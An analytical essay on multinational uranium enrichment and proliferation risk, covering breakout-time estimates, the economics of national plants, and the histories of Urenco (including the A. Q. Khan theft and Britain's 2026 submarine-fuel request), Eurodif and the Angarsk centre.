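With a national plant of this size, enrichment would probably take less time than preparation. Even 17 days is a small part of the few months the IAEA's expert group allowed. Adapting the plant need not take long. In 2010 Iran began producing uranium enriched to almost 20% with centrifuges it had installed to make 3.5% fuel.

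A host country that expels the foreign partners running its enrichment plant still has the machines. Foreign operation can therefore lengthen only the preparation time, by an amount that depends on what the host's own people know. A host that developed the technology itself can carry on alone. For a black-box plant, Glaser (2009), in *Internationalization of the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*, concluded that local operators would still learn how the centrifuges perform and most of the principles of the plant's layout, and would in time become good at running it. They would not learn how to manufacture the machines. Such a host could probably keep the plant going long enough to make material for one weapon, but it would struggle to enlarge the plant or replace it after an attack. It would have to learn to run the plant after expelling the foreigners only if they had done all the operating.

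Nobody had tried black-box enrichment plants in a country that others distrusted. Glaser noted that those sold or planned by 2009 were in China, the United States and France, which already had nuclear weapons.

The IAEA's experts still thought that a multinational staff offered better protection than a national plant. Expelling the staff would alienate the partners, perhaps bring retaliation, and alert everyone else. The experts hoped this alert would come within the three months needed to respond, but for a plant this large, three months may be too long. They also suggested that a host could promise in advance to return the equipment, accept continued safeguards or give up its right to leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. A government that has just expelled its partners may well ignore those promises, although breaking them would make sanctions easier to justify.

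Partners can also divide the work so that none of them does all of it. By the time the experts wrote, Urenco had concentrated plant design in Britain, centrifuge manufacture in the Netherlands and research in Germany. The experts expected a country leaving Urenco to be able to keep its plant running but to find it hard to make centrifuges for new capacity. That would hamper a long weapons programme much more than a quick attempt to build one bomb.

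A country whose only enrichment plant is abroad would have to build its own capacity after a break with its partners. Glaser's comparison of past centrifuge programmes suggests that a state needs 15 to 20 years to go from initial research to a working pilot plant, and that outside help saves only a few of those years. A country that had already begun research would need less time, and Glaser expected the work to become easier as industrial tools improved. The larger risk is a secret centrifuge plant. A country with a hidden capacity of 5,000 SWU a year would have a breakout time of about 11 months starting from natural uranium but only about four starting from LEU, so LEU obtained legitimately as fuel could later save it time.

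A country with a claim on a fuel bank is in much the same position. If it hosts the reserve, it could seize the low-enriched uranium but would have no machines to enrich it further.

The formula does not include a country's shareholding, because capacity after a break depends on where the plant is. A state could seize all 100,000 SWU from a plant on its own soil without owning any of it, but would have no capacity from a plant abroad even if it owned the whole plant. *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers*, written jointly by the National Academies and Russia's academy of sciences, notes that part-ownership of Eurodif had not given Iran access to Eurodif's enrichment services.

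Shareholders can still use their votes to make a plant safer. They could insist on shipping LEU out as soon as the plant makes it, so the host would have to start from natural uranium and need 17 days of enrichment instead of seven. Also keeping the plant at half the size would double that to 34 days, and putting it in another country would add years.

### The Princeton proposal of 2015

Glaser, Mian and von Hippel published their calculation in June 2015, shortly before the final agreement with Iran, because they worried about what would happen when its limits expired. Iran wanted to replace the Russian fuel it imported for Bushehr with its own. That would mean producing 27 tonnes of uranium enriched to 3.5% a year, which takes more than 100,000 SWU. Glaser and colleagues estimated that if Iran used such a plant for weapons, it could make enough material for 20 weapons a year from natural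 uranium, or 50 from its own reactor-grade uranium. Neighbours were already reacting, and Prince Turki bin Faisal, the former head of Saudi intelligence, had promised that whatever the Iranians had, "we will have, too".

Their remedy was to use the ten years of restrictions to turn Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz into a multinational one. Some of Iran's neighbours and one or more of the six powers would buy shares. The price would reflect what capacity costs at a large commercial plant, so Iran would keep subsidising its less efficient machines until they became competitive. The partners would not have to supply any technology, but they could have full access to the plant. All six powers already knew how to build centrifuges, so letting their staff in would not spread that knowledge. This does not hold for the neighbours, whom the plan most needed to attract. Middle Eastern governments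 might later add their own inspectorate, as Argentina and Brazil had done.

A jointly owned Natanz would be on Iran's soil and use Iran's technology, the arrangement in which, by the formula, a host loses least by expelling its partners. With 100,000 SWU of capacity, it would need as many days to enrich enough uranium for a bomb as a plant of the same size owned by Iran alone. The calculation therefore supports keeping the plant small more than it supports changing its owners.

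The case for partners has to rest on monitoring and on the effect on neighbouring states. In *Building on the Iran Deal*, which the three wrote with the former Iranian diplomat Seyed Hossein Mousavian, they argued that partners could keep watch on Iran's uranium purchases and centrifuge manufacture after the agreement's special inspections had ended. That would help detect a secret plant, which the breakout calculation for Natanz leaves out. They also expected a regional plant to weaken the neighbours' reasons for building their own. Both benefits are plausible, but nobody has measured either. The idea of a multinational plant came up again in the 2025 negotiations.

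In 2015 the United States could argue that Iran did not need a national enrichment plant, because the United States itself ran the world's largest nuclear power programme without one. The Princeton researchers made this point, but it is weaker now that Washington is paying for new American-owned plants.

### When a national plant pays

Enrichment is only part of the cost of nuclear fuel, and fuel accounts for little of the cost of nuclear electricity because building the reactor is so expensive. According to the National Academies, fresh fuel is typically less than 10% of the total. Based on figures from the US Congressional Budget Office, the share is about 13%.

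A plant, on the other hand, costs a great deal however little it produces. A 2006 policy memorandum in The American Interest, a US magazine, estimated that even a small one would cost more than $1 billion to build, or about $150 million a year over forty years once operation, maintenance and security were included. Buying enrichment for a 1,000-megawatt reactor cost less than $15 million a year. The memorandum concluded that a national plant made economic sense only for a country with at least ten such reactors and potentially large markets. The figure of ten is roughly $150 million divided by $15 million, so it is a rule of thumb. It also assumes that $150 million a year would pay for a plant able to serve all ten reactors, and such a plant would need a capacity of a million SWU or more.

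Prices have risen since then, though how much depends on the contract. US power companies paid an average of $108.70 per SWU in 2025, 11% more than the year before, according to the *Uranium Marketing Annual Report* (2026) from EIA, the US government's energy statistics agency. That is close to the $90 to $110 that the IAEA's experts reported for immediate purchases in 2005, before adjusting for inflation. The price for immediate purchase is now much higher, and rose from $193 to $200 during 2025, according to Urenco's *Full Year 2025 Audited Results*. Most US buyers still pay less because they buy largely through long-term contracts.

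At the average US price, enrichment for one reactor costs $11 million to $13 million a year, so a plant costing $150 million a year would need about twelve to fourteen reactors to break even. At $200 per SWU, the high end of today's prices, it would need six to eight. But the $150 million estimate dates from 2006, and US consumer prices have risen by about 60% since. Adjusting for that raises the number at $200 per SWU to ten to twelve, close to the first estimate and far more than the one or two reactors a small nuclear program has.

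Higher uranium prices do little to change this, because a country without its own mines pays the same price for uranium whether it enriches at home or abroad. Uranium sold for about $86 a pound at the end of April 2026, according to Nuclear News' *Uranium prices reflect strong outlook, raise supply questions* (2026).

The present shortage is largely political. Russia is the largest supplier, and Western governments have not yet managed to stop their power companies from buying from it. Russia supplied 26% of the enrichment that US power companies bought in 2025, and 22.6% of the European Union's, according to official figures reported by S&P Global. The American supplier Centrus needed government waivers to import the material it had promised customers for 2026 and 2027. European companies have been building up stocks.

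A shortage makes a guaranteed supply more valuable, but it is a poor reason to start a national programme from nothing, because Urenco and Orano expect to add capacity within a few years, long before a newcomer could develop its own centrifuges. Even the United States, with more than ninety reactors, has not left enrichment to the market. Its Energy Department awarded $2.7 billion for domestic enrichment in January 2026, according to Crux Investor, an investment website.

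### The plant as insurance

Glaser thought economists' objections to small national plants were weaker than they seemed. A government might see the extra cost as an insurance premium. If it paid $500 per SWU at home when the market price was $125, its nuclear electricity would cost less than 10% more. A country that only wanted to supply itself would not have to compete with Urenco, and fairly basic centrifuges would be enough.

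The premium is that small only if enough reactors share it. On the American Interest figures, a country with two or three reactors would pay about four times the market price, as Glaser assumed. A country with one would pay ten times the market price, which would add about $17 to each megawatt-hour, roughly a third of what nuclear electricity cost at the time.

Stockpiling fuel is cheaper than running a national enrichment plant. At the prices the National Academies used, a spare year's fuel for a reactor like Bushehr would have had a one-time cost of $40 million to $80 million, at most about half of one year's spending on a small enrichment plant. Power companies seldom hold that much fuel because it ties up money, but South Korea had about a year's supply, partly because it makes its own fuel assemblies. A stockpile protects against a short interruption and gives a country time to find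 another supplier. It would run out during a boycott of many years, and a national plant would then have an advantage, provided the country could also get uranium.

The record gives little reason to pay for either. The academies found that no power reactor had ever shut down for lack of fuel, although India, which was excluded from the international uranium market, had to run some of its reactors well below full power. Buyers have grounds for distrust. In 1974 the US government, which then supplied most of the non-communist world, announced that its enrichment plants were fully booked, and took no new orders until 1978. But those customers turned to other suppliers or built their own plants, and several sellers now compete.

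The low price and reliable supply of enriched fuel make a national plant a bad investment for most countries, but they also make fuel assurances worth little. Glaser called such assurances largely a solution to a problem that most countries "do not face". In 2007 about 80% of the world's nuclear electricity came from countries that had enrichment plants or belonged to Urenco or Eurodif. The only large users of enriched fuel outside that group were South Korea and Ukraine.

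A typical fuel bank would not protect buyers from high prices, including today's. The scheme IAEA staff proposed in 2007 would release fuel only after a political interruption of supply, and the academies suggested charging the market price for the fuel. Some developing countries doubted that the scheme would work even after such an interruption, because a supplier whose consent was needed to release the fuel could refuse.

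A better guarantee also might not sway the countries that cause most concern. The National Academies observed that economics had not historically decided which countries pursued enrichment. Japan mainly wanted energy security, while some others had weapons programmes. A good offer of fuel could still help tell them apart, because a government that turned it down could no longer cite fear of a cut-off, and others would look harder at its motives. But a refusal would not prove bad intent because, as Glaser pointed out, a state with no interest in weapons might still prefer an expensive plant of its own to giving up a right permanently.

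## Urenco: the operating record of a consortium that shares technology

Judged by breakout time, a state with a shared enrichment plant on its own soil keeps nearly all of its ability to produce uranium for a weapon. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands chose that arrangement in 1970, when they agreed to pool their centrifuge work. Their company, Urenco, opened its first commercial plants in 1977.

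### Why three countries pooled their centrifuges

By the late 1960s all three countries had working centrifuges, but the Dutch were short of money. Bannink's *URENCO 1970‒2020*, a history from the Laka Foundation, a Dutch anti-nuclear documentation centre, describes a Dutch test installation that started up in 1968 with 70 centrifuges, half the number planned. A few weeks later all 70 imploded at once. The Dutch were negotiating with Britain and West Germany at the time, and they kept the accident secret.

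Britain had more experience, having enriched uranium by diffusion at Capenhurst, in north-west England, since the 1950s. Its tests showed by about 1968 that centrifuges would be cheaper. West Germany could draw on research going back to the Second World War, and on a smaller, more powerful machine developed in the Soviet Union by captured German and Austrian scientists.

All three governments expected a boom in nuclear power and did not want to depend on the United States for fuel. Washington supplied almost all the enriched uranium in Western Europe and did not let its customers reprocess the spent fuel to extract plutonium. Britain and West Germany wanted that plutonium, officially for a new type of reactor that would save uranium. Bannink adds that enriching uranium at home also kept open two routes to a bomb, one using highly enriched uranium and the other plutonium. The technology did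 allow both, but this does not prove that the governments wanted a weapons option.

A purely German plant would have been hard for the neighbours to accept. West Germany had renounced the manufacture of nuclear weapons in 1954, but it did not sign the Non-Proliferation Treaty until November 1969. In March 1969, ministers meeting in London had agreed that each country would build a pilot plant, with the German one in the Dutch town of Almelo "for political reasons", in Bannink's words. Some people in the Netherlands still objected. In May 1970 a communist youth organisation held its annual camp in Almelo, with 2,500 people, and campaigned under the slogan "No A-bomb via Almelo".

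The forecasts of a boom were wrong. When the first commercial plants opened at Capenhurst and Almelo in 1977, demand was only half of the world's enrichment capacity. Urenco made no profit until 1983, and the three governments paid most of the cost of research and construction. The company then grew quickly because centrifuges use so little electricity and American efforts to replace the old US diffusion plants failed. By mid-2026 it had orders worth €27.3 billion, according to its *Half Year 2026 Unaudited Financial Results* (2026). The founders got the cheap, independent supply they wanted, but only after years of public subsidy.

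### What each partner can block

The three foreign ministries signed the Treaty of Almelo on 4 March 1970, and it came into force in July 1971 (official English text: UK Government, *Collaboration in the Development and Exploitation of the Gas Centrifuge Process*, 1971). Each country, or a company it nominates, has the right to an equal share. The British and Dutch governments now own a third each, and the German power companies RWE and E.ON split the remaining third (World Nuclear News, *Urenco reports order book at record levels*).

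Despite the equal thirds, each plant was more or less a national one for the first two decades. Urenco was only a joint sales organisation, and a sister company coordinated research. In 1993 the partners turned Urenco into a holding company that owned all the plants, so the Netherlands, for example, came to own a third of the German plant.

The three governments exercise control through a Joint Committee, which has one representative from each country and must decide unanimously. No one can send centrifuge technology, equipment or enriched uranium from the collaboration outside the three countries without the committee's consent. The committee also approves the sites of major plants and changes in the company's ownership, settles questions about safeguards and secrecy, and can give the company binding orders. None of the three governments may exploit centrifuges commercially on its own. If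 one wants to start a new commercial research programme, it must first offer the work to the joint company, which has four months to accept.

In Article VI, the three governments promise, "jointly and separately", that nothing from the collaboration will help a non-nuclear-weapon state to get a bomb. The definition of such a state expressly includes members of the treaty, so Britain and the Netherlands must ensure that Germany does not misuse the technology, and Germany has the same duty towards the Netherlands. Britain does not count as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it had exploded a bomb before 1967, but it is covered by a further promise that the joint company will not produce weapon-grade uranium "for the manufacture of nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices". This wording leaves out other military uses, such as submarine fuel.

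The treaty also requires safeguards and provides for visits between the partners to check that the procedures are working. After ten years a member could leave on one year's notice, compared with three months under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The articles on secrecy, peaceful use and safeguards stay in force after a withdrawal until the parties agree on replacements.

Because the committee must decide unanimously, a single government can stop an export, but a government under suspicion can also stop the committee from acting against it. Baruch had tried to remove this kind of veto from the American plan of 1946. A dispute about the treaty can go to arbitration unless another member refuses on security grounds. According to Bannink, the partners came to force decisions by threatening to end the treaty, as in a quarrel over Brazil, but carrying out that threat would also end their joint control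 of the technology.

The attempted sale of the company in 2013 shows the committee's influence over ordinary business. Hibbs and Rengifo (2013), in *Would Urenco's Sale Pose a Proliferation Risk?*, recount that Britain wanted to sell its third to reduce the national debt, and that RWE and E.ON had been trying to sell for over a decade, largely for business reasons. Germany's decision in 2011 to give up nuclear power made the two companies more determined to sell. The Dutch government agreed to a sale on the condition that the three governments could approve new shareholders, take away their voting rights and dismiss directors who created a proliferation risk. The other sellers and some potential buyers objected that nobody would buy shares on those terms. The sale did not go through, and the same owners still hold the same thirds. Overcapacity in the enrichment market probably also put buyers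 off.

### Germany under watch, and with a plant

Urenco made it harder for West Germany to misuse enrichment in secret. The first German machines ran on Dutch soil, where a German government could not have seized them. The treaty barred a separate commercial programme, and German centrifuge engineers worked with British and Dutch colleagues who would have known if the Germans had begun to misuse the technology. Inspectors from Euratom, the European atomic energy community, checked the material.

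That partly changed in 1985, when a plant began operating at Gronau, just inside Germany. Gronau can now perform more than 3 million SWU a year. By the Princeton researchers' figures, the plant, once adapted, could enrich enough natural uranium for one weapon in less than a day.

Whether Urenco raised or lowered latency depends on what each country would have done without it. West Germany had the industry, the money and its own centrifuge design, and would very likely have built a plant anyway. The consortium probably gave it a more open plant than it would have built alone, and some years later. The Netherlands could pay for only 70 test machines in 1968 and might never have built a commercial plant alone, but it now hosts one of the largest in the West. The consortium probably created a Dutch weapons option that would not otherwise have existed, although no Dutch government has shown any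 interest in using it.

Neither country has tried to build a bomb. That fits the view that shared plants restrain the partners, but both countries also had American protection through NATO and had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. No partner has ever expelled the others from a plant, so the alarm that an expulsion is supposed to raise has never been tested.

### How A. Q. Khan took the designs

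The worst failure in Urenco's history involved Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, rather than a partner government. Khan had studied in West Berlin, Delft and Leuven, and in 1972 he joined FDO, an engineering laboratory in Amsterdam that did contract work for Urenco's Dutch partner. He visited the Almelo site, and in the autumn of 1974 he spent about two weeks there helping to translate German design papers for a more advanced centrifuge into Dutch.

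India had tested a nuclear device that May, and Khan wrote to Pakistan's prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, offering to help with enrichment. A colleague at FDO, Frits Veerman, grew suspicious and warned his superiors. In October 1975 the laboratory moved Khan to less sensitive work, and in December he left for Pakistan and stayed there. Ruud Lubbers, the Dutch economics minister at the time and later prime minister, said in 2005 that the CIA had asked the Dutch not to arrest Khan because it wanted to keep watching him.

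Khan brought back designs for Dutch and German centrifuges and a list of the European firms that made the parts. The list mattered almost as much as the designs. Pakistan's buyers went to some of the same firms for special steel, valves and electrical equipment. They could often buy these legally because export controls covered complete centrifuges better than components. Pakistan was producing highly enriched uranium within about a decade of Khan's return and tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

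A Dutch court sentenced Khan in his absence to four years in prison in 1983 for trying to obtain secret information. An appeal court overturned the conviction two years later because the authorities had not properly served him with the summons.

Khan's network supplied centrifuge technology to Iran from the late 1980s and later to Libya and North Korea. Hibbs and Rengifo trace secret programmes in Pakistan, Libya and Iran to his theft. Iran's oldest type of centrifuge, the basis for the 2015 breakout estimates, descends from a Dutch design. Hibbs and Rengifo also count Iraq among the states that stole centrifuge technology. Iraq got it from a small group of German engineers who had worked for a centrifuge contractor and sold their knowledge in the late 1980s.

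Sharing exposed the German design to Khan, but he could have stolen the Dutch design from a purely Dutch programme, since his employer was a Dutch contractor. The German papers were at Almelo because the partners had pooled their work under an arrangement meant to calm fears about Germany. The political decision to put German machines in the Netherlands probably also helped to bring the papers there.

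The partners signed an agreement on security and classification on the same day as the treaty, and the Joint Committee had authority over it. Secrecy still failed, because a subcontractor's staff saw far more than their jobs required and because authorities who had a warning let the suspect go. Every additional partner brings more contractors of this kind. Leaked drawings also do permanent damage because nobody can take back the information, whereas bombing or an embargo can stop a seized plant.

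Security has improved since. According to Hibbs and Rengifo, the three countries have had a common system for protecting data since at least the mid-1990s, with support from their counter-intelligence and police services. The Dutch remained the most cautious partner, and their parliament debated the next big change to the consortium at length.

### A separate company for the technology

That change began in 2003, when Urenco moved its centrifuge design and manufacturing into a new subsidiary, the Enrichment Technology Company (ETC). France's nuclear group Areva, whose enrichment business is now Orano, bought half of ETC because it wanted centrifuges to replace Eurodif's diffusion plant, which used a lot of electricity. Urenco and Areva continued to compete in selling enrichment.

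Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and France set the rules in the Treaty of Cardiff, which they signed in 2005 and which took effect in July 2006. The UK Government's *Collaboration in Centrifuge Technology* (2007) contains the text. A Quadripartite Committee, again acting only unanimously, supervises ETC and decides on any transfer of its technology beyond the four countries. Urenco and Areva are entitled to as many centrifuges as they certify they need for their enrichment operations, but Article VII requires the governments to ensure that owning shares in ETC does not give anyone access to its secrets.

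France paid for half of ETC without getting the right to see how its centrifuges work. The National Academies noted that even a centrifuge factory in France or the United States might be staffed only by ETC's own people. France also accepted limits that Britain had not. Nobody may use ETC centrifuges on French territory to make weapon-grade uranium for bombs, and every French plant that has them must remain under IAEA safeguards. The corresponding ban in the Treaty of Almelo applies to the joint company and does not mention a plant that the British state might build for itself.

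Urenco's American plant needed a separate treaty. The three Urenco governments and the United States concluded the Treaty of Washington in 1992 to allow a joint venture using the European process. *URENCO Vertrag von Washington* (2012) contains the text. Urenco first planned to build in Louisiana but built in New Mexico instead, where production began in 2010. POWER's *America’s Only Commercial Uranium Enricher Is Privately Building a New Plant* puts the company's investment there at about $5 billion. The Treaty of Paris of 2011 allowed for a French-owned plant in the United States with ETC machines. Orano now plans one in Tennessee, and the US nuclear regulator aims to decide on the licence by 30 April 2027.

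In principle, all these plants are black boxes, including Urenco's own in Europe. ETC makes and installs the centrifuges and keeps the designs to itself. Somebody in Khan's position would now find the full designs in one company, whereas in the 1970s they were spread among plant operators and national laboratories.

In practice the black box has gaps, which Hibbs and Rengifo call "gray" areas. Safety regulators need design information to license a plant, so ETC has shared some secret design details with a small number of people at the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. It has also shared some with a few employees of Urenco's American subsidiary and with the workers who assemble centrifuges for installation. Formal agreements cover each exchange, and the information is divided so that no recipient gets all of it. Another gap is that operators learn how the machines behave by running a cascade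 for years, as Glaser pointed out.

The black box also protects less against a partner government than against a thief or a foreign host. ETC has sites in all three partner countries, at Almelo, Capenhurst and Jülich, so a partner government that decided to break its promises would have centrifuge experts within its borders, whichever company employed them. In France and the United States, the black box protected trade secrets and reduced the chance of another leak. Both countries were already nuclear powers, so their experience is weak evidence for the black-box plant that some now suggest for Saudi Arabia.

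### Britain asks for submarine fuel

On 29 June 2026 Urenco announced that the British government had formally asked it to help restore a supply of reactor fuel for defence. The fuel is for the submarines that carry or protect Britain's nuclear weapons. Their reactors run on weapon-grade uranium, which Britain stopped producing in 1962 and has since obtained from the United States. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *United Kingdom asks Urenco to support its military enrichment program* connects the request to doubts about future American supply. The United States has produced no highly enriched uranium since 1992 and draws on surplus from its old stock. Dependence on America was one of the reasons for founding Urenco, and it was now also a reason to use the consortium for a military purpose.

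Britain could try to produce the material in Urenco's commercial plant at Capenhurst. The Treaty of Almelo does not forbid this, because submarine fuel is not a nuclear weapon. Capenhurst is on the list of sites open to IAEA safeguards, but Britain's agreement with the agency is voluntary. The panel concludes that Britain could legally withdraw military material from inspection. The partners would be a bigger obstacle, because they share ownership of the plant and founded the company for civilian purposes.

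The panel thinks a separate British plant with ETC centrifuges would be more practical. The treaty bans only "commercial exploitation" outside the partnership, and a plant that makes submarine fuel for the navy would not sell its product. The panel finds that neither treaty gives the partners legal power to stop it.

That conclusion may be slightly too strong. Article IV of the Treaty of Almelo and Article IX of the Treaty of Cardiff both forbid a government to use information received under the treaty for anything except the collaboration, unless the parties agree otherwise. A partner could argue that a military plant relying on shared designs therefore needs everyone's consent. Britain could answer that it is buying finished machines from a company and that much of the knowledge was originally British. An arbitrator might never hear the argument, because Britain could object to arbitration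 on security grounds.

The partners do have a practical way to refuse. Britain needs centrifuges made by ETC, and the Treaty of Cardiff guarantees supply for the enrichment operations of Urenco and Areva, not for a British military plant. Urenco and Orano each own half of ETC. The panel points out that the Dutch, German or French side could instruct its representatives in these companies to vote against the sale. Such a veto would be an internal company matter, so the public might never learn how anyone voted.

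The Dutch government answered the same day and did not try to use this power. The foreign minister wrote to parliament that Britain had reserved the right, when Urenco was founded, to use the company's technology for national defence, and that Urenco was "obliged to cooperate". The cabinet believed that the British plan contributed to the security of the Netherlands and its allies. In an accompanying memo, the government described the request as compatible with both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Treaty of Almelo, and declined to give further details. It gave no sign that it would ask parliament for approval.

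The articles of the 1970 treaty contain no such reservation. The panel could not establish whether anyone wrote one down at the time, although the treaty's wording leaves room for it. Either Urenco has a duty to help and the partners never had a veto over this use, or it has no such duty and the Dutch gave up their veto without a public debate. France is unlikely to object, because its own plant, which uses ETC centrifuges, already supplies low-enriched uranium for French naval reactors.

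This makes the British request a poor test of whether partners can restrain a member. The partners could have refused, but the Dutch did not want to refuse an ally that already had the bomb and was asking for fuel. Article VI would apply in full to a similar request from Germany or the Netherlands if the purpose were a weapon. But the episode shows that a consortium stays civilian only as long as its owners want it to. In 2013 a European expert told Hibbs and Rengifo that if an outside shareholder tried to sway a decision important to proliferation, "the Netherlands would say no". When Britain asked thirteen years later, the Netherlands agreed within a day, though Britain was a founder rather than an outside shareholder and the security situation in Europe was much worse.

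The consequences could extend to the voluntary halt on making material for nuclear weapons, which Britain, France, Russia and the United States all observe. Britain would be producing weapons-grade uranium again and would have to find a way to show that none of it went into bombs.

### Germany's reported purchase

Germany made no public statement in the weeks after the request. The International Panel on Fissile Materials suggested that the German government might still be deciding or might prefer to avoid the debate. The panel also noted that the government was under less pressure to speak because private companies held the German shares.

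The German government may soon buy the third of Urenco that RWE and E.ON own. On 12 November 2026, a new €4 billion item for buying and holding stakes in energy companies appeared in the draft federal budget for 2027. The newspaper *Die Welt* reported that the money was for the Urenco stake, according to a news agency report that BÖRSE ONLINE carried the next day. Sources in the Bundestag, the German parliament, confirmed the plan to the agency, while the ministries and the companies declined to comment. According to *Die Welt*, the utilities wanted to sell because a fuel producer was no longer of strategic use to them after Germany's nuclear exit, and because Urenco was becoming more involved in military work at Britain's request.

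*Tysklands energiplan* (Stenlund 2026) relays a report by the business newspaper *Handelsblatt* that Britain itself had asked Germany to step in so that the company would stay in European hands. Unnamed government sources said that there had been American interest in buying a stake and that ministers had moved quickly to prevent it. These reported motives do not suggest that Germany wants the shares in order to hold Britain back. The accounts are anonymous and the deal is confidential, but they fit the Dutch response, in which support for an ally also came first.

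German politicians are divided over the plan. Roderich Kiesewetter, a Christian Democrat who specialises in defence, welcomed it, according to *Kiesewetter begrüßt geplanten Urenco-Einstieg des Bundes* (2026). Mona Neubaur, the Green economy minister of North Rhine-Westphalia, where Gronau lies, also heads the state's nuclear supervision. She told Wyputta (2026), in *Atomare Rüstung*, that the reports stunned her, and she objected to spending such a sum and to supporting the company's turn from energy towards military uses.

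The Bundestag scheduled its final vote on the budget for 27 November (Hausding, 2026, *Ausgaben von 555,94 Milliarden Euro für 2027 geplant*). Even with the money budgeted, the German government would still have to make the purchase. That would give it a direct vote in Urenco and, through Urenco, a say in whether ETC supplies the centrifuges, though it would not be a formal answer to Britain. At present, the government would have to persuade two power companies that want to leave.

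## Eurodif and Angarsk: the operating record of shares without technology

Unlike Urenco's founding states, the foreign shareholders in Eurodif and the Angarsk centre bought into enrichment in another country without getting access to the technology. Their shares add almost nothing to their capacity to develop nuclear weapons, but they depend on the host country to deliver the enriched uranium, and in both ventures one shareholder has fallen out with the host.

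### What Eurodif's shareholders bought

France, Belgium, Spain and Sweden formed Eurodif in 1973, according to the National Academies. Sweden withdrew in 1974 and Iran took its place. The Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment* lists Belgium, France, Iran, Italy and Spain as the founders, which seems to be the membership after Iran replaced Sweden.

According to an older report quoted in FAS's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, France held 28% of Eurodif's shares, Italy 25%, and Belgium and Spain 11% each. The remaining 25% belonged to Sofidif, a holding company owned 60% by France and 40% by Iran. Iran therefore indirectly owned 10% of Eurodif. It could hardly have used Sofidif's stake to block France, which owned most of Sofidif, although Wikipedia's *Georges-Besse plant* describes the stake as giving Iran a blocking minority. If France directed Sofidif's votes, it controlled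 53% of the votes in Eurodif.

Each partner financed part of the plant in southern France and agreed to buy all of its own enrichment there. Iran's share gave it the right to buy 10% of the output. The plant could eventually perform 8 million SWU a year, so Iran's tenth would have supplied five or six large reactors. In 1975 the partners set up another company, Coredif, to study future demand and build a second plant if demand justified it. Iran took 20% of Coredif directly and held about 5% more through Eurodif, so it was on course to become a bigger partner.

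Eurodif operated under French law alone, whereas Urenco is backed by a treaty. The foreign partners sat on the board, but the Arms Control Association points out that without access to the technology they could find it hard to judge some decisions, such as whether to invest in new equipment. Eurodif did well as a business, and by the mid-2000s it was supplying almost 100 reactors around the world. Belgium, Italy and Spain have no enrichment plants today, though it is unclear whether any of them would have built one without Eurodif.

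### Who broke the agreement with Iran

Iran lent the French Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion in 1974 to build the Eurodif plant, and in 1977 it paid $180 million in advance for enrichment. The Stimson Center, a US think tank, says that the Shah had wanted Iran to make its own reactor fuel and that Washington persuaded him to import it instead. Iran may therefore have accepted a share in Eurodif in place of a national plant, although the Shah's wish to make fuel does not show that he planned to build such a plant.

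The Islamic Revolution came in 1979, the year the French plant started up. According to the Arms Control Association, the new government cancelled Iran's agreement with Eurodif and stopped paying, because Ayatollah Khomeini initially had no interest in nuclear power. French legal records support this account. *Republic of Iran and Others v. Sociétés Eurodif and Sofidif*, a summary of a 1982 judgment, refers to "repudiation of agreements by new regime in Iran". The report of *Ministry for Economic and Financial Affairs (Iran) v Société Framatome* attributes a similar dispute with the reactor builder Framatome to the new government's decision to drop the Shah's nuclear programme.

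Iran then demanded its loan back with interest, while France argued that Iran owed more than the $180 million for enrichment that the Shah had ordered. Eurodif and Sofidif, the company through which Iran held its shares, sued Iran for damages and got a court to freeze the loan repayments owed to Iran.

The Paris Court of Appeal lifted the freeze in April 1982. According to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif*, the court accepted that creditors could sometimes freeze a foreign state's commercial assets, and nobody disputed that the loan had paid for an enrichment plant. But the court found the money immune because it would become ordinary public funds once Iran had it back. The companies appealed to the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court, and won.

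The two governments eventually took the dispute out of the French courts. In May 1987 Iran's parliament approved an agreement to send the loan to international arbitration, with France repaying $330 million of it, according to MEES's *Financial and Banking News*. The governments reached a final settlement at the end of 1991. Iran received $1.6 billion in all for the loan and interest, and an export insurer covered part of the French companies' losses. US consumer prices had more than doubled since 1974, so Iran got back less in real terms than it had lent.

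France did not refuse to deliver until around the time of this settlement. Iran had become interested in nuclear power again and asked for enriched uranium under the old contract. France refused, saying the contract had expired in 1990. At the time of the refusal, Iran was under Western sanctions and still owned its share of Sofidif.

The settlement seems to have ended Iran's claim to fuel. The website Akhbarboom reproduces a French text from about 2006 describing the 1991 accords, apparently from the French side. According to this text, Iran has no access to the technology and no right to take enriched uranium, and Sofidif can only take part in Eurodif's supervisory board and collect dividends. Iran thus kept its investment but lost the fuel supply it had invested to secure.

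Later accounts often merge the events of 1979 with those of 1991. The Stimson Center writes that the Europeans "reneged on the agreement" after the revolution, but the court records show that Iran repudiated it first. Iran has a stronger case about 1991. France may have been legally correct that the contract had expired, but it expired while the two sides were disputing it, and France could have offered a new one if it had wanted Iran as a customer.

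The refusal did little practical harm, since Iran had no working power reactor until 2011. But it showed that a part-owner could be left without fuel, and Iranian officials have cited it ever since to argue for enriching uranium at home.

### Russia's offer and the rules at Angarsk

The Angarsk centre grew out of an offer to Iran. According to Loukianova's *The International Uranium Enrichment Center at Angarsk*, Russia's foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, proposed a jointly owned venture in November 2005 that would process and enrich Iranian uranium at plants in Russia. A few days before a Russian delegation was due to discuss the idea in January 2006, Iran announced that it would restart its own enrichment work.

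On 25 January President Vladimir Putin presented a broader version, a network of international fuel centres open to any country that kept its non-proliferation promises. Russia also had a commercial motive. One industry official thought such a venture could "reinvigorate" the country's nuclear industry. *International Uranium Enrichment Centre in Angarsk and International Assurances of Supply* (Ruchkin, 2007) listed wider use of nuclear energy as the centre's first objective and a lower risk of proliferation as the second.

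Russia and Kazakhstan signed the centre's founding agreement in May 2007. The IAEA's *Establishment, structure and operation of the International Uranium Enrichment Centre* (2007) gives Russia's description of the rules. Members would get guaranteed access to enrichment, but no enrichment technology or secret information. The centre would be a joint-stock company that could pay dividends. The member governments would appoint a joint advisory committee, probably with an IAEA representative. A country that kept its non-proliferation commitments had to be sure of getting the centre's services "whatever the turn of events".

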